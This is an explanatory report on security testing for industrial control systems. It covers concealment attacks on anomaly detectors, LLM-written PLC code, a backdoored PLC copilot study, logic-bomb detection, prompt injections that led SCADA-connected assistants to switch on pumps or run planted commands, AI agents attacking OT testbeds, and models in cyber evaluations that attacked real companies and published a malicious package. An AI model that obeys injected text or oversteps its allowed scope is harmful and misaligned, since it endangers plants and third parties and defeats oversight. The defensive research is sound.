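*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, 2019) studied attackers who, unlike those in SWaT, try to deceive the detector by also changing some sensor readings so that the plant appears normal. On data from iTrust's water distribution testbed, altering 4 of 82 sensors cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. The method also worked on types of detector that the attacker had not studied, and it ran in real time on an industrial testbed.

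*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises this work and a separate study by Zizzo and colleagues, who hid real attacks on SWaT by altering readings from an average of 2.87 of the 12 sensors their detector monitored. In the Erba study, replaying old sensor data worked badly once the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the readings. An attacker therefore needs some understanding of the process and the ability to rewrite readings on the plant's network. This is demanding, but Goh and colleagues' attackers could already rewrite readings.

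A test has to include attacks that falsify a small group of sensor readings and keep them consistent with one another. Security testers can make these changes in a recording and count how often the detector still raises an alarm. This takes specialists and probably some weeks for each plant. The test can also show which few sensors an attacker would most need to control. The plant can then add independent sensors that measure the same quantities and do not report over the same network.

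### Evidence from real plants

Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, compared 11 detectors on a real facility and a simulated one. The real facility circulates liquid sodium to study heat transfer and has 143 data channels. The simulated one is the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that researchers have long used for such tests. Blakely altered recordings of normal operation to imitate attacks, using the same method for both facilities, and set every detector to a 0.1% false-positive rate.

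For four of the imitated attacks, the table gives the share of altered readings that the best detector of each kind flagged. Classical detectors are older statistical methods such as PCA.

| Imitated attack | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural | Real plant, classical | Real plant, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
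| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Replayed old readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural detectors never flagged more than 12% of the altered readings on the real plant. The classical detectors flagged every altered reading in seven of the nine attacks tested there. At the same severity, a conventional alarm on high and low limits caught almost nothing, so a good detector adds protection. No detector flagged replayed readings on either plant.

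This is weak evidence against neural networks in general. Blakely did not tune them for each plant, and both processes ran at a steady state nearly all the time. Blakely expects neural detectors to do better during start-ups and shutdowns, which the recordings did not include. The two facilities also differ in ways other than one being real and the other simulated. Still, a buyer who had chosen a neural detector based on the simulator results would have got much worse performance than expected at this plant.

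*What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) tested detectors on records from the French electricity company EDF. Many of them raised the same false alarm for 20 March 2007, when a high river flow followed by a peak spring tide made clogging likely. No emergency shutdown followed, perhaps because staff had acted in time. The detectors had found a rare event worth knowing about, but not the fault they were meant to detect. EDF does not yet use any of these methods in operation.

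The same counting problem has arisen on SWaT itself. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes a detector, based on physical rules, that raised no false alarms in normal operation. A few of the plant's motorised valves failed from time to time, but the researchers did not count the resulting alarms as false because the detector could not distinguish a fault from an attack. That is reasonable for a maintenance team, which wants to know about a broken valve, but a security team that had to investigate each alarm as a possible attack would count them as false.

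### What to measure before installation

A buyer should start by working out how many alarms its staff can handle. If each takes ten minutes to check, 29 alarms would take nearly five hours of an eight-hour shift. The vendor then sets a threshold that meets this limit and may not change it during the test. The plant runs the detector in shadow mode and logs every alarm, with faults in a separate column. The detector needs only a copy of the plant's data, so most of the cost is staff time spent checking alarms.

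Some of this work doesn't require a plant. In December 2023, iTrust ran SWaT and its water distribution testbed together for 100 hours without attacks and recorded the results. At one reading per second, a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate should raise about 360 false positives on the SWaT recording. If a vendor's detector, trained on the 2015 data, raised tens of thousands, the vendor would learn within an afternoon how badly the detector copes with a plant that has changed.

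For each simulated attack, testers should record how long the detector took to raise an alarm, because point adjustment gives the same credit for an alarm in the first minute as for one in the last. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a stricter rule that counts an attack as detected only if the alarm comes within a set number of readings. That number should depend on the physical process. If a tank would overflow 30 minutes after an attack starts and an operator needs 20 minutes to confirm the problem and close a valve, the alarm has to come within ten minutes. Counting each attack once also keeps a detected ten-hour attack from hiding missed short ones.

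Testing after process changes takes more planning, but much of it fits into normal maintenance. Operators can switch to the backup pumps, flush a filter and move a set point within its usual range, then count the extra alarms. They should repeat these tests and the simulated attacks in a different season and after every retraining, because an update that reduces the alarms may also have trained the detector to treat an attack as normal.

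Sensors fail far more often than anyone attacks them, and a failed sensor can keep a detector from noticing an attack. Blakely found that a method that looks for sudden changes did worse than guessing when sensors froze, with an AUC below 0.5, because a frozen sensor's readings vary less than a healthy one's. PCA, which compares levels, separated the same frozen sensors from healthy ones perfectly. The change-based method did no better than guessing on readings shifted by a constant amount. An engineer can freeze, shift or delete one sensor at a time in a recording and run the detector again, which might take a few days for a plant of SWaT's size. The same runs should include a simulated attack elsewhere in the plant, to check that one broken sensor doesn't hide it.

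Live trials are the most demanding option because, unlike recorded attacks, human attackers respond to what they find. iTrust's *Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS)* describes exercises in which participants attack SWaT in real time while vendors and researchers test their detection products. A good result applies to SWaT and not to the buyer's plant, since two industrial control systems are rarely identical, as Wolsing (2026) notes in a dissertation on industrial intrusion detection.

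## Language models that write controller code or connect to plant software

The anomaly detectors on the Singapore testbed could only raise alarms. Language models are moving closer to the equipment in two ways, which need very different tests. Some engineers use a model to write the program that a PLC will run. The model's work ends when the program is finished, so engineers can read, simulate and freeze the program like any other. Other people connect a model to the plant's software, where it reads documents and live data and may change settings. Its next action depends on the text it has just read, so there is no finished program to test.

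### How models write PLC code

Much PLC code is written in Structured Text, one of the languages in the international standard for PLC programming. Schneider Electric's *Engineering at scale* (2025), a blog post from a company that sells control equipment, describes the usual arrangement, in which an engineer types a description of what the system should do, an AI copilot generates the code, and experts review and validate it before it goes into the plant.

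*AutoPLC* (2024) describes a research tool that writes code for two common PLC programming platforms at an average cost of $0.13 a task. On a set of 914 tasks, more than 90% of its programs compiled, meaning the platform accepted them as valid code. Schneider Electric says copilots help with skill gaps. But a plant that uses a copilot because it has few PLC programmers also has few people who can review the code.

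### Programs that compile and still go wrong

In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested PLC programs written by eight language models, each with four ways of generating code. They ran the generated programs beside reference programs on 301 tasks and compared every output after every scan, which is one pass through the PLC's control cycle. About 84% of the generated programs compiled, but only 72% matched the reference throughout, so roughly one in seven of the programs that compiled behaved wrongly. When the models wrote code without any extra checking steps, the share that matched fell from 87% on tasks with a reference program of up to 20 lines to 49% on tasks where it had more than 80.

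A faulty program can produce correct outputs for most of a test. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrote a program that was supposed to pass values along a row of four memory bits. The program updated the bits in the wrong order, so one new value overwrote the whole row. The outputs were wrong for two scans, then a reset hid the error, and the final outputs were correct. Chen and colleagues found that, of 157 failures, checking only the final scan would have missed 98, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. An engineer who watches a SCADA screen during a factory test also sees only some of the scans, so the test equipment should record all of them and check them automatically.

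Checking that a generated program matches a reference program does not test how it works with the machinery it controls. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects generated programs to simulated equipment that takes time to respond. In one example, the program signals a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift goes up without the part. At a waterworks, the same mistake could start a pump before its valve has opened.

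OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 84% of both the easy and the medium tasks, but only 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs had to share equipment. Some programs completed the task but broke a safety rule. On the hard tasks that involved moving machinery into position, 65% of GPT-5.5's runs broke at least one. Kim, Lee and colleagues also adapted four published methods that check and repair the code before delivering it, but none was consistently better than asking the model directly. The tasks came from manufacturing, and nobody has compared the simulated machines with physical ones, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a model would perform at any particular waterworks. Newer models may also do better. The drop from medium to hard tasks is more useful than the percentages themselves, because many processes in a plant share equipment.

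### What a formal proof covers

Simulation tests only the situations someone thought of, whereas formal verification can in principle cover every possible sequence of inputs. An engineer writes a property, such as "the chlorine pump never runs while no water is flowing". A program called a model checker then either proves that the code can never break the property or finds a sequence of inputs that makes the code break it.

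A checker can use *k*-induction to prove that a property holds for an unlimited number of scans. It first confirms that the property holds for the first *k* scans. It then confirms that whenever the property has held for *k* scans in a row, it also holds in the next one. Together, the two steps cover every later scan. The method is practical enough for industrial use. According to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), the European physics laboratory CERN developed PLCverif, a checker for Siemens PLC code that has been in production since 2019.

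Model checking proves only the stated properties. This matters more when a language model has written the code, because some tools ask the model to write the properties too. Kim, Lee and colleagues describe a program that passed all its generated checks but could not do its job. It had to release a part onto a receiver, but it waited for confirmation that the receiver had the part before letting go, so it waited forever. The checks missed this because the properties contained the same misunderstanding. CrowdStrike's validator failed in the same way, because it relied on the definitions file that contained the error. Someone who runs the process and has not seen the generated code should write the properties.

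The checker may also run out of time before reaching a result. *SemaPLC* (2026), which describes a tool that uses PLCverif to check generated code, counts these inconclusive results as failures. A buyer should do the same, because otherwise a vendor could report that its checker "found no violations" in a program it never finished checking.

### A backdoor in the code generator

Someone could also tamper with a copilot so that it produces harmful code. In *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots*, An, Xiaoxia and colleagues (2026) built such a model to see whether anyone would notice. Their attack, STBack, further trains an ordinary language model on pairs of requests and programs. When a request contains a particular trigger, the matching program contains malicious logic. They designed six kinds of malicious logic for PLCs and refined the programs in three automated stages to make them look normal.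 The trigger also looks harmless because it fits the meaning of an ordinary request.

The attack succeeded 83% of the time on average across several models. The malicious programs were more than 95% similar in meaning to clean ones and got past the quality checks. The researchers report that existing defences did not work against the trigger.

To carry out this attack, someone has to train the model or supply its training examples. That could be a dishonest supplier or a stranger who offers a free PLC-coding model for download. This route is open to fewer attackers than stealing a password, and the study provides no evidence that any commercial copilot contains a backdoor. But the attacker may not need much access to the training data. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (2025) reports that 20 poisoned examples among 454,451 were enough to plant a backdoor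 in models that summarize code, which is a different task from writing PLC programs.

Testing the copilot will probably not reveal a backdoor, because a plant could give it thousands of requests and get good code every time if none of them contained the trigger. Testing the program the copilot writes is more promising, since any malicious logic has to be in that program.

### Searching a program for hidden triggers

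A logic bomb is malicious PLC logic that lies dormant until some condition occurs. It passes commissioning because the attacker chooses a condition that will not occur during the tests. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs Using ESBMC-PLC+*, used a model checker to look for such conditions. It searches for inputs that make the program hang or break a safety property, and any it finds are the trigger.

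The checker had been skipping the contents of function blocks, the reusable units that make up much PLC code. The logic bombs were in those blocks, so the checker could not distinguish a clean program from a malicious one. Plant staff can find this kind of gap in an afternoon by inserting a known logic bomb into a copy of one of their own programs and checking that the tool reports it.

After the fix, results depended heavily on the type of bomb:

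| Programs tested | Bombs found | False alarms on clean programs |
|---|---|---|
| Public set of water-treatment programs | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Programs based on the SWaT testbed, first version | 149 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| The same, with harder arithmetic in the bombs | 73 of 150 | 0 of 150 |

The two SWaT results come from a mode in which the tool makes rough assumptions about code it can't translate. In its strict mode, it found 75 of the 150 bombs in the first version and none in the harder second version, where the bombs repeatedly multiply a number by itself and the checker times out on the arithmetic.

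Dantas and colleagues also say that the method cannot find a bomb that neither hangs the PLC nor breaks a stated property. For example, it would miss logic that raised the chlorine dose on certain days but stayed within every limit the engineers had written down. They did not test code from STBack, so the 99% result may not apply to it.

A plant can still test generated code about as thoroughly as any other PLC code. The checker usually takes less than a second per program. Most of the work is writing the properties, which takes an engineer perhaps two or three days for a small pumping station. Simulation and a hardware-in-the-loop test follow, but the plant should be doing those anyway. Once the program has passed, it stays the same until someone changes it. If engineers regenerate it with a newer copilot, they have to repeat the tests on the new program.

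### An assistant that switched on a pump

A model connected to live systems has no such fixed program. *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, a July 2025 post by veganmosfet, who blogs about industrial security, shows what can happen. Veganmosfet had found a free connector that lets a language model read and write values in WinCC, the SCADA software from Siemens. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. Veganmosfet built a simple mock-up of WinCC and connected it to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, through Anthropic's desktop app.

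In the test, a user asked the model to summarise a PDF attached to an email. The document looked like a request for a pay rise, but it also contained text invisible to a human reader that told the model to switch on a pump. The model produced a normal summary but also followed this prompt injection and switched on the pump.

The app would normally have required permission first, but in this scenario the engineer had grown tired of the requests and clicked "always accept". According to veganmosfet, the connector had no bug because it carried out the model's instructions exactly.

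In November 2025, in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, the same blogger repeated the experiment with six models and a more general SCADA mock-up, hiding the text on a web page. The description of the tool that changed values warned that it controlled real industrial equipment, yet all six models switched on the pump. One version of the hidden text worked on four publicly downloadable models, which ranged from 4 billion to 230 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI's GPT-4o needed a different text, and GPT-5 took considerably more effort.

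One person ran these demonstrations on simulated systems, with no count of failed attempts, so they don't measure how often an attack would succeed. The agent in the second experiment also had no permission step. The demonstrations do show that a warning in the tool's description can fail, and that a tester who gives up after one attempt may wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

### Instructions planted in logs

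Plant operators also want models to read logs and explain faults. Attackers can often hide instructions to the model in these logs, because many systems record the text that caused an error, including text typed by outsiders.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured the risk with agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems. Shah wrote 32 attacks, hid them in realistic logs and error reports, and ran each one five times on eight models. The test system intercepted the agents' commands, so none took effect. The first two columns of figures show how often a model tried to run the planted command word for word. In one set of runs, the model's instructions allowed it to investigate and fix problems, and in the other they told it only to report. The last column counts runs in which a model allowed to fix problems tried any dangerous command, planted or not.

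| Model | Planted command, allowed to fix | Planted command, told only to report | Any dangerous command, allowed to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% |
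| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% |

Telling a model not to fix anything is free, and it helped every model that had followed the planted commands, though Llama still ran nearly a third of the planted commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but in 19.4% of runs it tried dangerous commands of its own. Noticing an attack was not enough to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the attack in 128 of 160 runs and still tried a dangerous command in 25. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed the obviously malicious part of a planted command and ran the rest.

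Some cloud companies sell filters that scan text for injected instructions before it reaches a model. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none. Amazon's does not inspect the results that tools return. An open-source filter caught one attack and raised a false alarm on a harmless log. All the filters that could inspect the text recognised the same attacks when Shah removed the surrounding log entries, so a vendor that tests its filter on attack phrases alone will report much better results than its customers get.

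Some of the failures occurred without an attacker. On ten harmless logs, some recording repairs that staff had already finished, Llama tried dangerous commands in 44% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. A plant's maintenance records are full of finished repairs, so an agent that reads "reset the pump controller" in last month's record could reset it again today.

Shah wrote the attacks by hand and used a simple pattern-matching program to decide which commands were dangerous. The agents could run almost any command, which real products may not allow. The rates are therefore most useful for comparing models and instructions, and are probably higher than a well-designed product would produce. A broader benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), reports that on average 19.6% of attacks on agents succeeded when a language model judged the results, and 15.4% under a simpler automatic rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6's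 rate was only 3.2% because a spending limit cut its runs short. A buyer who sees an unusually low figure should ask whether the agent finished the task.

### Why passing a list of attacks proves little

If a vendor tries 160 attacks on its assistant and none succeeds, as in Claude Sonnet 4.6's verbatim results, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, by Shah's calculation. At that rate, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰).

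More tests reduce this uncertainty, but slowly. If the plant wants less than a 1% chance of a successful attack over 200 attempts, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.005%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 test attacks with no successes, by the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the rate. The plant would have to repeat these tests whenever the vendor changed the model.

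Even 60,000 clean results would apply only to attacks like the ones on the vendor's list. Attackers adjust their attempts based on the results, as veganmosfet did with GPT-5, rather than picking at random from that list, and they can now use AI to speed up the search. They can also practise on other models. In a public competition with more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models, attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on 44% to 81% of the others they were tried on, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026).

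Test attacks are still worth running because one success is enough to show that a product is unsafe, and the results help a buyer choose between products. They also take little time because the test sets already exist. But a plant can't conclude from a clean result that a determined attacker would fail too.

### Do newer models solve the problem?

Vendors can reasonably answer that models are getting better at resisting injection, and the evidence partly supports them. In Shah's tests, GPT-4o ran the planted command in more than half the runs, while Anthropic's two models from early 2026 ran it in 8.8% and 0%. The competition's 464 participants could see the whole conversation but succeeded in only 3.2% of their attempts. Success rates against individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

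Low rates still add up. At 0.5% an attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026 and reported by VentureBeat, show the effect of persistence directly:

| Where the model worked | Safeguards | After 1 attempt | After 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | None | 0% | 0% |
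| Operating a computer through its screen | None | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | On | Not reported | 57.1% |

If each attempt on the second row had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative success rate would have passed 78.6% after about eight attempts. It took up to 200, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. That is encouraging, but the safeguards still left attackers with better than even odds, and the same model went from no failures to frequent ones when its surroundings changed. Before using a published figure, a plant has to check that the vendor measured it with tools and documents like the plant's own.

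The competition also found that a model's family and training mattered more to its safety than its capability did, so a plant can't assume that the most capable model is the safest. The models that went on sale in late 2026 may do better than all of these. Even if no attack succeeded against them, that result would cover only the attacks tried. A plant can remove the assistant's ability to run its pumps, so it has little reason to accept even a small chance of a stranger running them.

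### Testing what the assistant is able to do

The alternative is to restrict the assistant so that a successful injection can't do much damage. Veganmosfet calls these limits hard guardrails, as opposed to soft ones such as instructions to the model, and advises removing every tool that can write to the SCADA system and turning off write access in the SCADA software as well. Shah similarly argues that an agent that can only read logs cannot change anything, no matter what the logs contain.

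A tester can check such a limit without involving the model, by logging in to a copy of the SCADA system with the assistant's account and trying to change every value. The test uses a copy because a successful attempt on the real system would move equipment. For a system with 5,000 values, a script that tries one a second can cover them all in 83 minutes. The result holds whatever text the model reads, until someone changes the permissions.

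Testers also have to look for ways the assistant could bypass the account's limits. The assistant may run on a computer that holds an engineer's saved password, or it may have a second tool that can run any command. Solar vendors' servers sometimes failed to check whether a user had permission, so the tester should send commands directly to the server as well as through the assistant's menus. A specialist would need a few days for all this. The plant should repeat the script after every update, since a new version may add tools.

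A read-only assistant can still leak data or give an operator bad advice. To guard against leaks, the plant can block the assistant's computer from sending data to the internet, then check the block in a few minutes by trying to send something. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes a log-search tool that applies this idea. The model sees sample lines from a log and writes a script to search the rest, and the script has no outgoing network connection. The script is a fixed piece of code, so for the most important logs a person can review it before it runs, as they could review controller code written by a model.

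Bad advice is harder to test for. An operator who trusts the assistant may carry out a planted instruction by hand, and no permission setting prevents that. This is one reason CISA and its partner agencies say language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in OT.

If a plant wants the assistant to change settings, the PLC should enforce the limits because it doesn't read text. For example, it could accept a chlorine set point only between two values that the plant's engineers have chosen, and allow only small changes in any hour. Testers send values at, just inside and just outside each limit. They should then assume that an attacker controls the assistant completely and use a hardware-in-the-loop test to hold the dose at the worst permitted value for days. If the water stays safe, an attack on the assistant can't make the dose unsafe; otherwise, the limits are too wide.

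Asking a person to approve each change is a weaker safeguard than a limit in the PLC, as the "always accept" button showed. Testers can measure how well human approval works by mixing five harmful requests into a day's routine ones during an exercise and counting how many the operators approve. An operator who approves 200 requests a week may be reading very few of them, so the plant should repeat the exercise after staff have had a few months to get used to the product.

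### AI tools that nobody approved

All these tests assume that the plant knows which AI products it has. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Australia's national science agency interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators between December 2025 and April 2026. At 26 of them, staff were using AI tools without approval. The other had blocked such tools early on. One interviewee estimated that 80% to 90% of staff were using unapproved tools.

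Staff mostly used AI tools for office work, such as drafting reports, summarising documents and looking up regulations. They used whatever was quick and free, often because the approved tools were slow to arrive. Some had uploaded engineering drawings and drafts for regulators to public chatbots. One operator's monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month about data leaving the organisation. The interviewees reported no serious harm and no unapproved AI agents.

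The absence of agents is reassuring, but most interviewees were managers, who may not know what their employees have set up. Some said employees had built their own systems to search company documents, and managers learned of these only when the employees wanted to share them. Administrators at some operators could install any software. An employee with that access could use a free download to connect a model to a SCADA system, much as veganmosfet did.

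Vendors are a second source of unapproved AI. Interviewees said vendors switched on AI features in products the operator already used, sometimes with only a mention in small print, and changed the underlying model without notice. A product could pass its acceptance test and later gain an assistant that can read and write plant data. Some operators turned off agent features for this reason. To catch other changes, engineers can list the accounts, tools and outside connections that exist on the day of acceptance and compare the list with the product after every update. That would take about an hour for each product, if the vendor lets them see the settings.

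Blocking public chatbots is less reliable, since staff can photograph a screen with their own phones and send the photo to a chatbot. Several operators preferred to monitor use and offer an approved alternative, although some staff kept using public tools. A block makes more sense on the engineering computers used to program PLCs, and a tester can check it by trying to reach the common AI services from each computer.

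Somebody could still use a chatbot at home and paste a few lines of its code into a PLC program. The interviewees described coding with unapproved tools as occasional and exploratory, but a PLC program doesn't record who or what wrote it. A plant should therefore apply the extra checks to every change to a PLC program, because checking only the code it knows a model wrote will miss these cases.

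## Security tests run with AI agents in 2026

AI agents that can operate plant software can also attack it, and in 2026 several organisations measured how well they do so on networks and equipment built for the tests. The results suggest that a product's security test should now assume a faster and cheaper attacker. In some tests that year, agents did harm by leaving what their operators believed was a closed simulation and breaking into real companies' systems.

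### Booz Allen's simulated factory

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran its exercise on an isolated testbed in Chantilly, Virginia, representing a manufacturing plant. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the testbed contained hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. Barriers divided the network into zones, as in a working factory.

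Booz Allen published its study of AI attacks on industrial systems on 6 October 2026 and did not name the two advanced models it used, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). Its staff told the models where the network segments began and ended and gave them some general directions. The models received no source code, engineering documents or guidance on operational technology. They needed human approval before exploiting any weakness or taking any action with a physical effect.

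The models met all eight objectives Booz Allen set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it within minutes.

The models also recovered from mistakes. One tried to alter the control-room display but changed the wrong version. When it noticed that nothing had happened, it worked out which version the operators were using and took over their screens. The same model found that one SCADA gateway held open, logged-in connections to 14 OT devices, including every PLC the model had identified. Anyone who controlled that gateway could have sent commands to all 14 devices while showing the operators false readings.

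Some defences worked for a while. Firewalls, barriers between zones and security software on the computers slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a motor's local-control setting blocked a remote start in one run. But the models often switched methods or found another route.

### How fast and how cheap

The models mostly used the devices' own communication protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could, but one run combined work that used to take several specialists days. The Polish attackers also got into controllers through factory passwords, so the tests that would have caught this are still the right ones to run first. Plants now have less time to fix what those tests find.

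A security test should also measure how quickly staff respond. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check and a real one arrives behind two false ones, staff start on it after 20 minutes. By then, an attacker as fast as the one in the 16-minute run is already in the control zone. Testers can replay an intrusion at that speed on a copy of the network and measure the time from the first alarm until someone cuts the link between the offices and the plant. If staff take too long, the plant could cut the link automatically. False alarms would then sometimes cut the link too, which is tolerable only if the plant has already shown that it can run disconnected.

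The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a hardened office network for a fictional research company and gave OpenAI's models the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

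Forescout had more difficulty in a September 2026 experiment, in which its researchers used Anthropic's Claude to adapt a known attack on one programmable logic controller (PLC) to a similar model. They had to steer Claude out of dead ends, correct false leads and supply technical detail throughout.

| Test | Model fees | Time | Human help during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI network, GPT-6.2 Astra (median run) | $168 | 15.4 hours | None |
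| AISI network, GPT-6 Astra (median run) | $429 | 42.6 hours | None |
| Forescout PLC, Claude Opus 4.6 (final stage only) | $536 | 8.5 hours | Extensive |

Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. An attacker who finds a factory password does not need to do that work, so for now the easiest attacks rely on ordinary weaknesses. Newer models may change this, since the one Forescout used dates from early 2026.

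A security test result can become outdated when a stronger model is released. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, so a vendor that had used it to test AISI's network would have reported that the defences held. A newer model from the same company would have proved that report wrong. A security report should therefore name the model and the date, and the buyer should ask for a new test when a much stronger model comes out. At $168 a run, testing after every monthly update would cost about $2,000 a year in model fees, although the staff and the testbed cost far more.

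### What one laboratory's exercise leaves open

Booz Allen chose both the objectives and the environment. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, adds that only independent replication could establish how broadly the results apply. Because the models are unnamed, a utility can't tell whether an ordinary criminal could rent them. The 16-minute figure is sensible to plan for, but it comes from a single run and doesn't show how long a typical intrusion would take.

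The human approvals make the result harder to interpret. Waiting for approval may have slowed the models down, but the approver could also stop a step that would have broken something. An attacker's agent would have no such check, so it might move faster, or it might crash a controller and lose its access.

The company also has a commercial interest, since it sells a product that steers attacking AI agents away from real systems. It says coordinated defences of this kind cut such attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. The exercise may still be sound, but neither result is independent evidence.

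AISI's test network had no industrial equipment and no security team watching it, and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned that it did not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

There is even less evidence from real attacks. In the roughly six months before Booz Allen's study, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. In May 2026 the security company Dragos reported that an intruder had used commercial AI models, mostly Claude, to search the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector management system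 as a possible route to operational technology (OT), but Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached any control equipment.

### Accepted commands and physical effects

If a programmable logic controller (PLC) accepts a forbidden command from a security tester, the tester has found a weakness but doesn't yet know what effect it could have. The control program may overwrite the new value on its next scan, or the process may not use the value.

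In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected four commercial programmable logic controllers (PLCs) to four simulated processes in a hardware-in-the-loop test. Agents based on five model families tried to push each process into a harmful state and hold it there. The agents started with a network connection to the PLC but did not know how its program was organised.

| How far the agent got | Runs (of 240) |
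|---|---|
| Never obtained a valid reading from the PLC | 98 |
| Obtained a reading but changed nothing the process used | 5 |
| Changed a value the process used, but did not hold the harmful state | 62 |
| Held the harmful state | 75 |

A test that stopped when the PLC accepted a relevant command would have counted 137 successful attacks instead of 75. It would also have treated all 137 as equally serious, although a brief fluctuation in a tank's level and an overflow need very different repairs. Testers can miss successful attacks too, because a physical effect may appear only some time after the command. A tester who watches the process for only a few seconds may wrongly record the command as harmless.

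For the chlorine loop, the test would therefore have to track the simulated concentration in the water until it settles and compare it with the limits for safe drinking water. This needn't take long. Zhou and colleagues' runs took about half an hour of PLC time each, or 118 hours in total, though a large water main responds much more slowly than a small tank.

The testers ignored the agents' own reports of progress. Recorders outside the agents' reach logged the network traffic and the state of the process, and a program applied fixed rules to those logs. Between runs, the testers reset each PLC and process and checked the reset, because a setting left over from one run could make the next look like a success.

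Among runs in which the agent changed a relevant value, 64.0% met the physical objective when the agent had a fuller view of the process, compared with 44.2% when it did not. Leaked plant readings may therefore help an attacker even if the leak gives no control, which is another reason to test whether a read-only assistant can send data out. The processes were simplified simulations, so these percentages do not transfer to a real plant.

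### When the test environment was connected to the internet

Anthropic regularly tests how well its new models can hack. In a typical exercise, testers describe a fictional company to the model and tell it to retrieve a piece of information from one of the company's machines. The models run without the security filters Anthropic adds to its released products, because the aim is to measure what they can do.

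On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found a fourth in August.

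Anthropic's models could reach the internet without escaping, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the connection open. The instructions described the exercises as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the models could look.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. A third model, which Anthropic uses internally, broke into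 another company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

The runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the connection at the time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After investigating further, it said in its September assessment that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly to finish the task. To test this, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action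 about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

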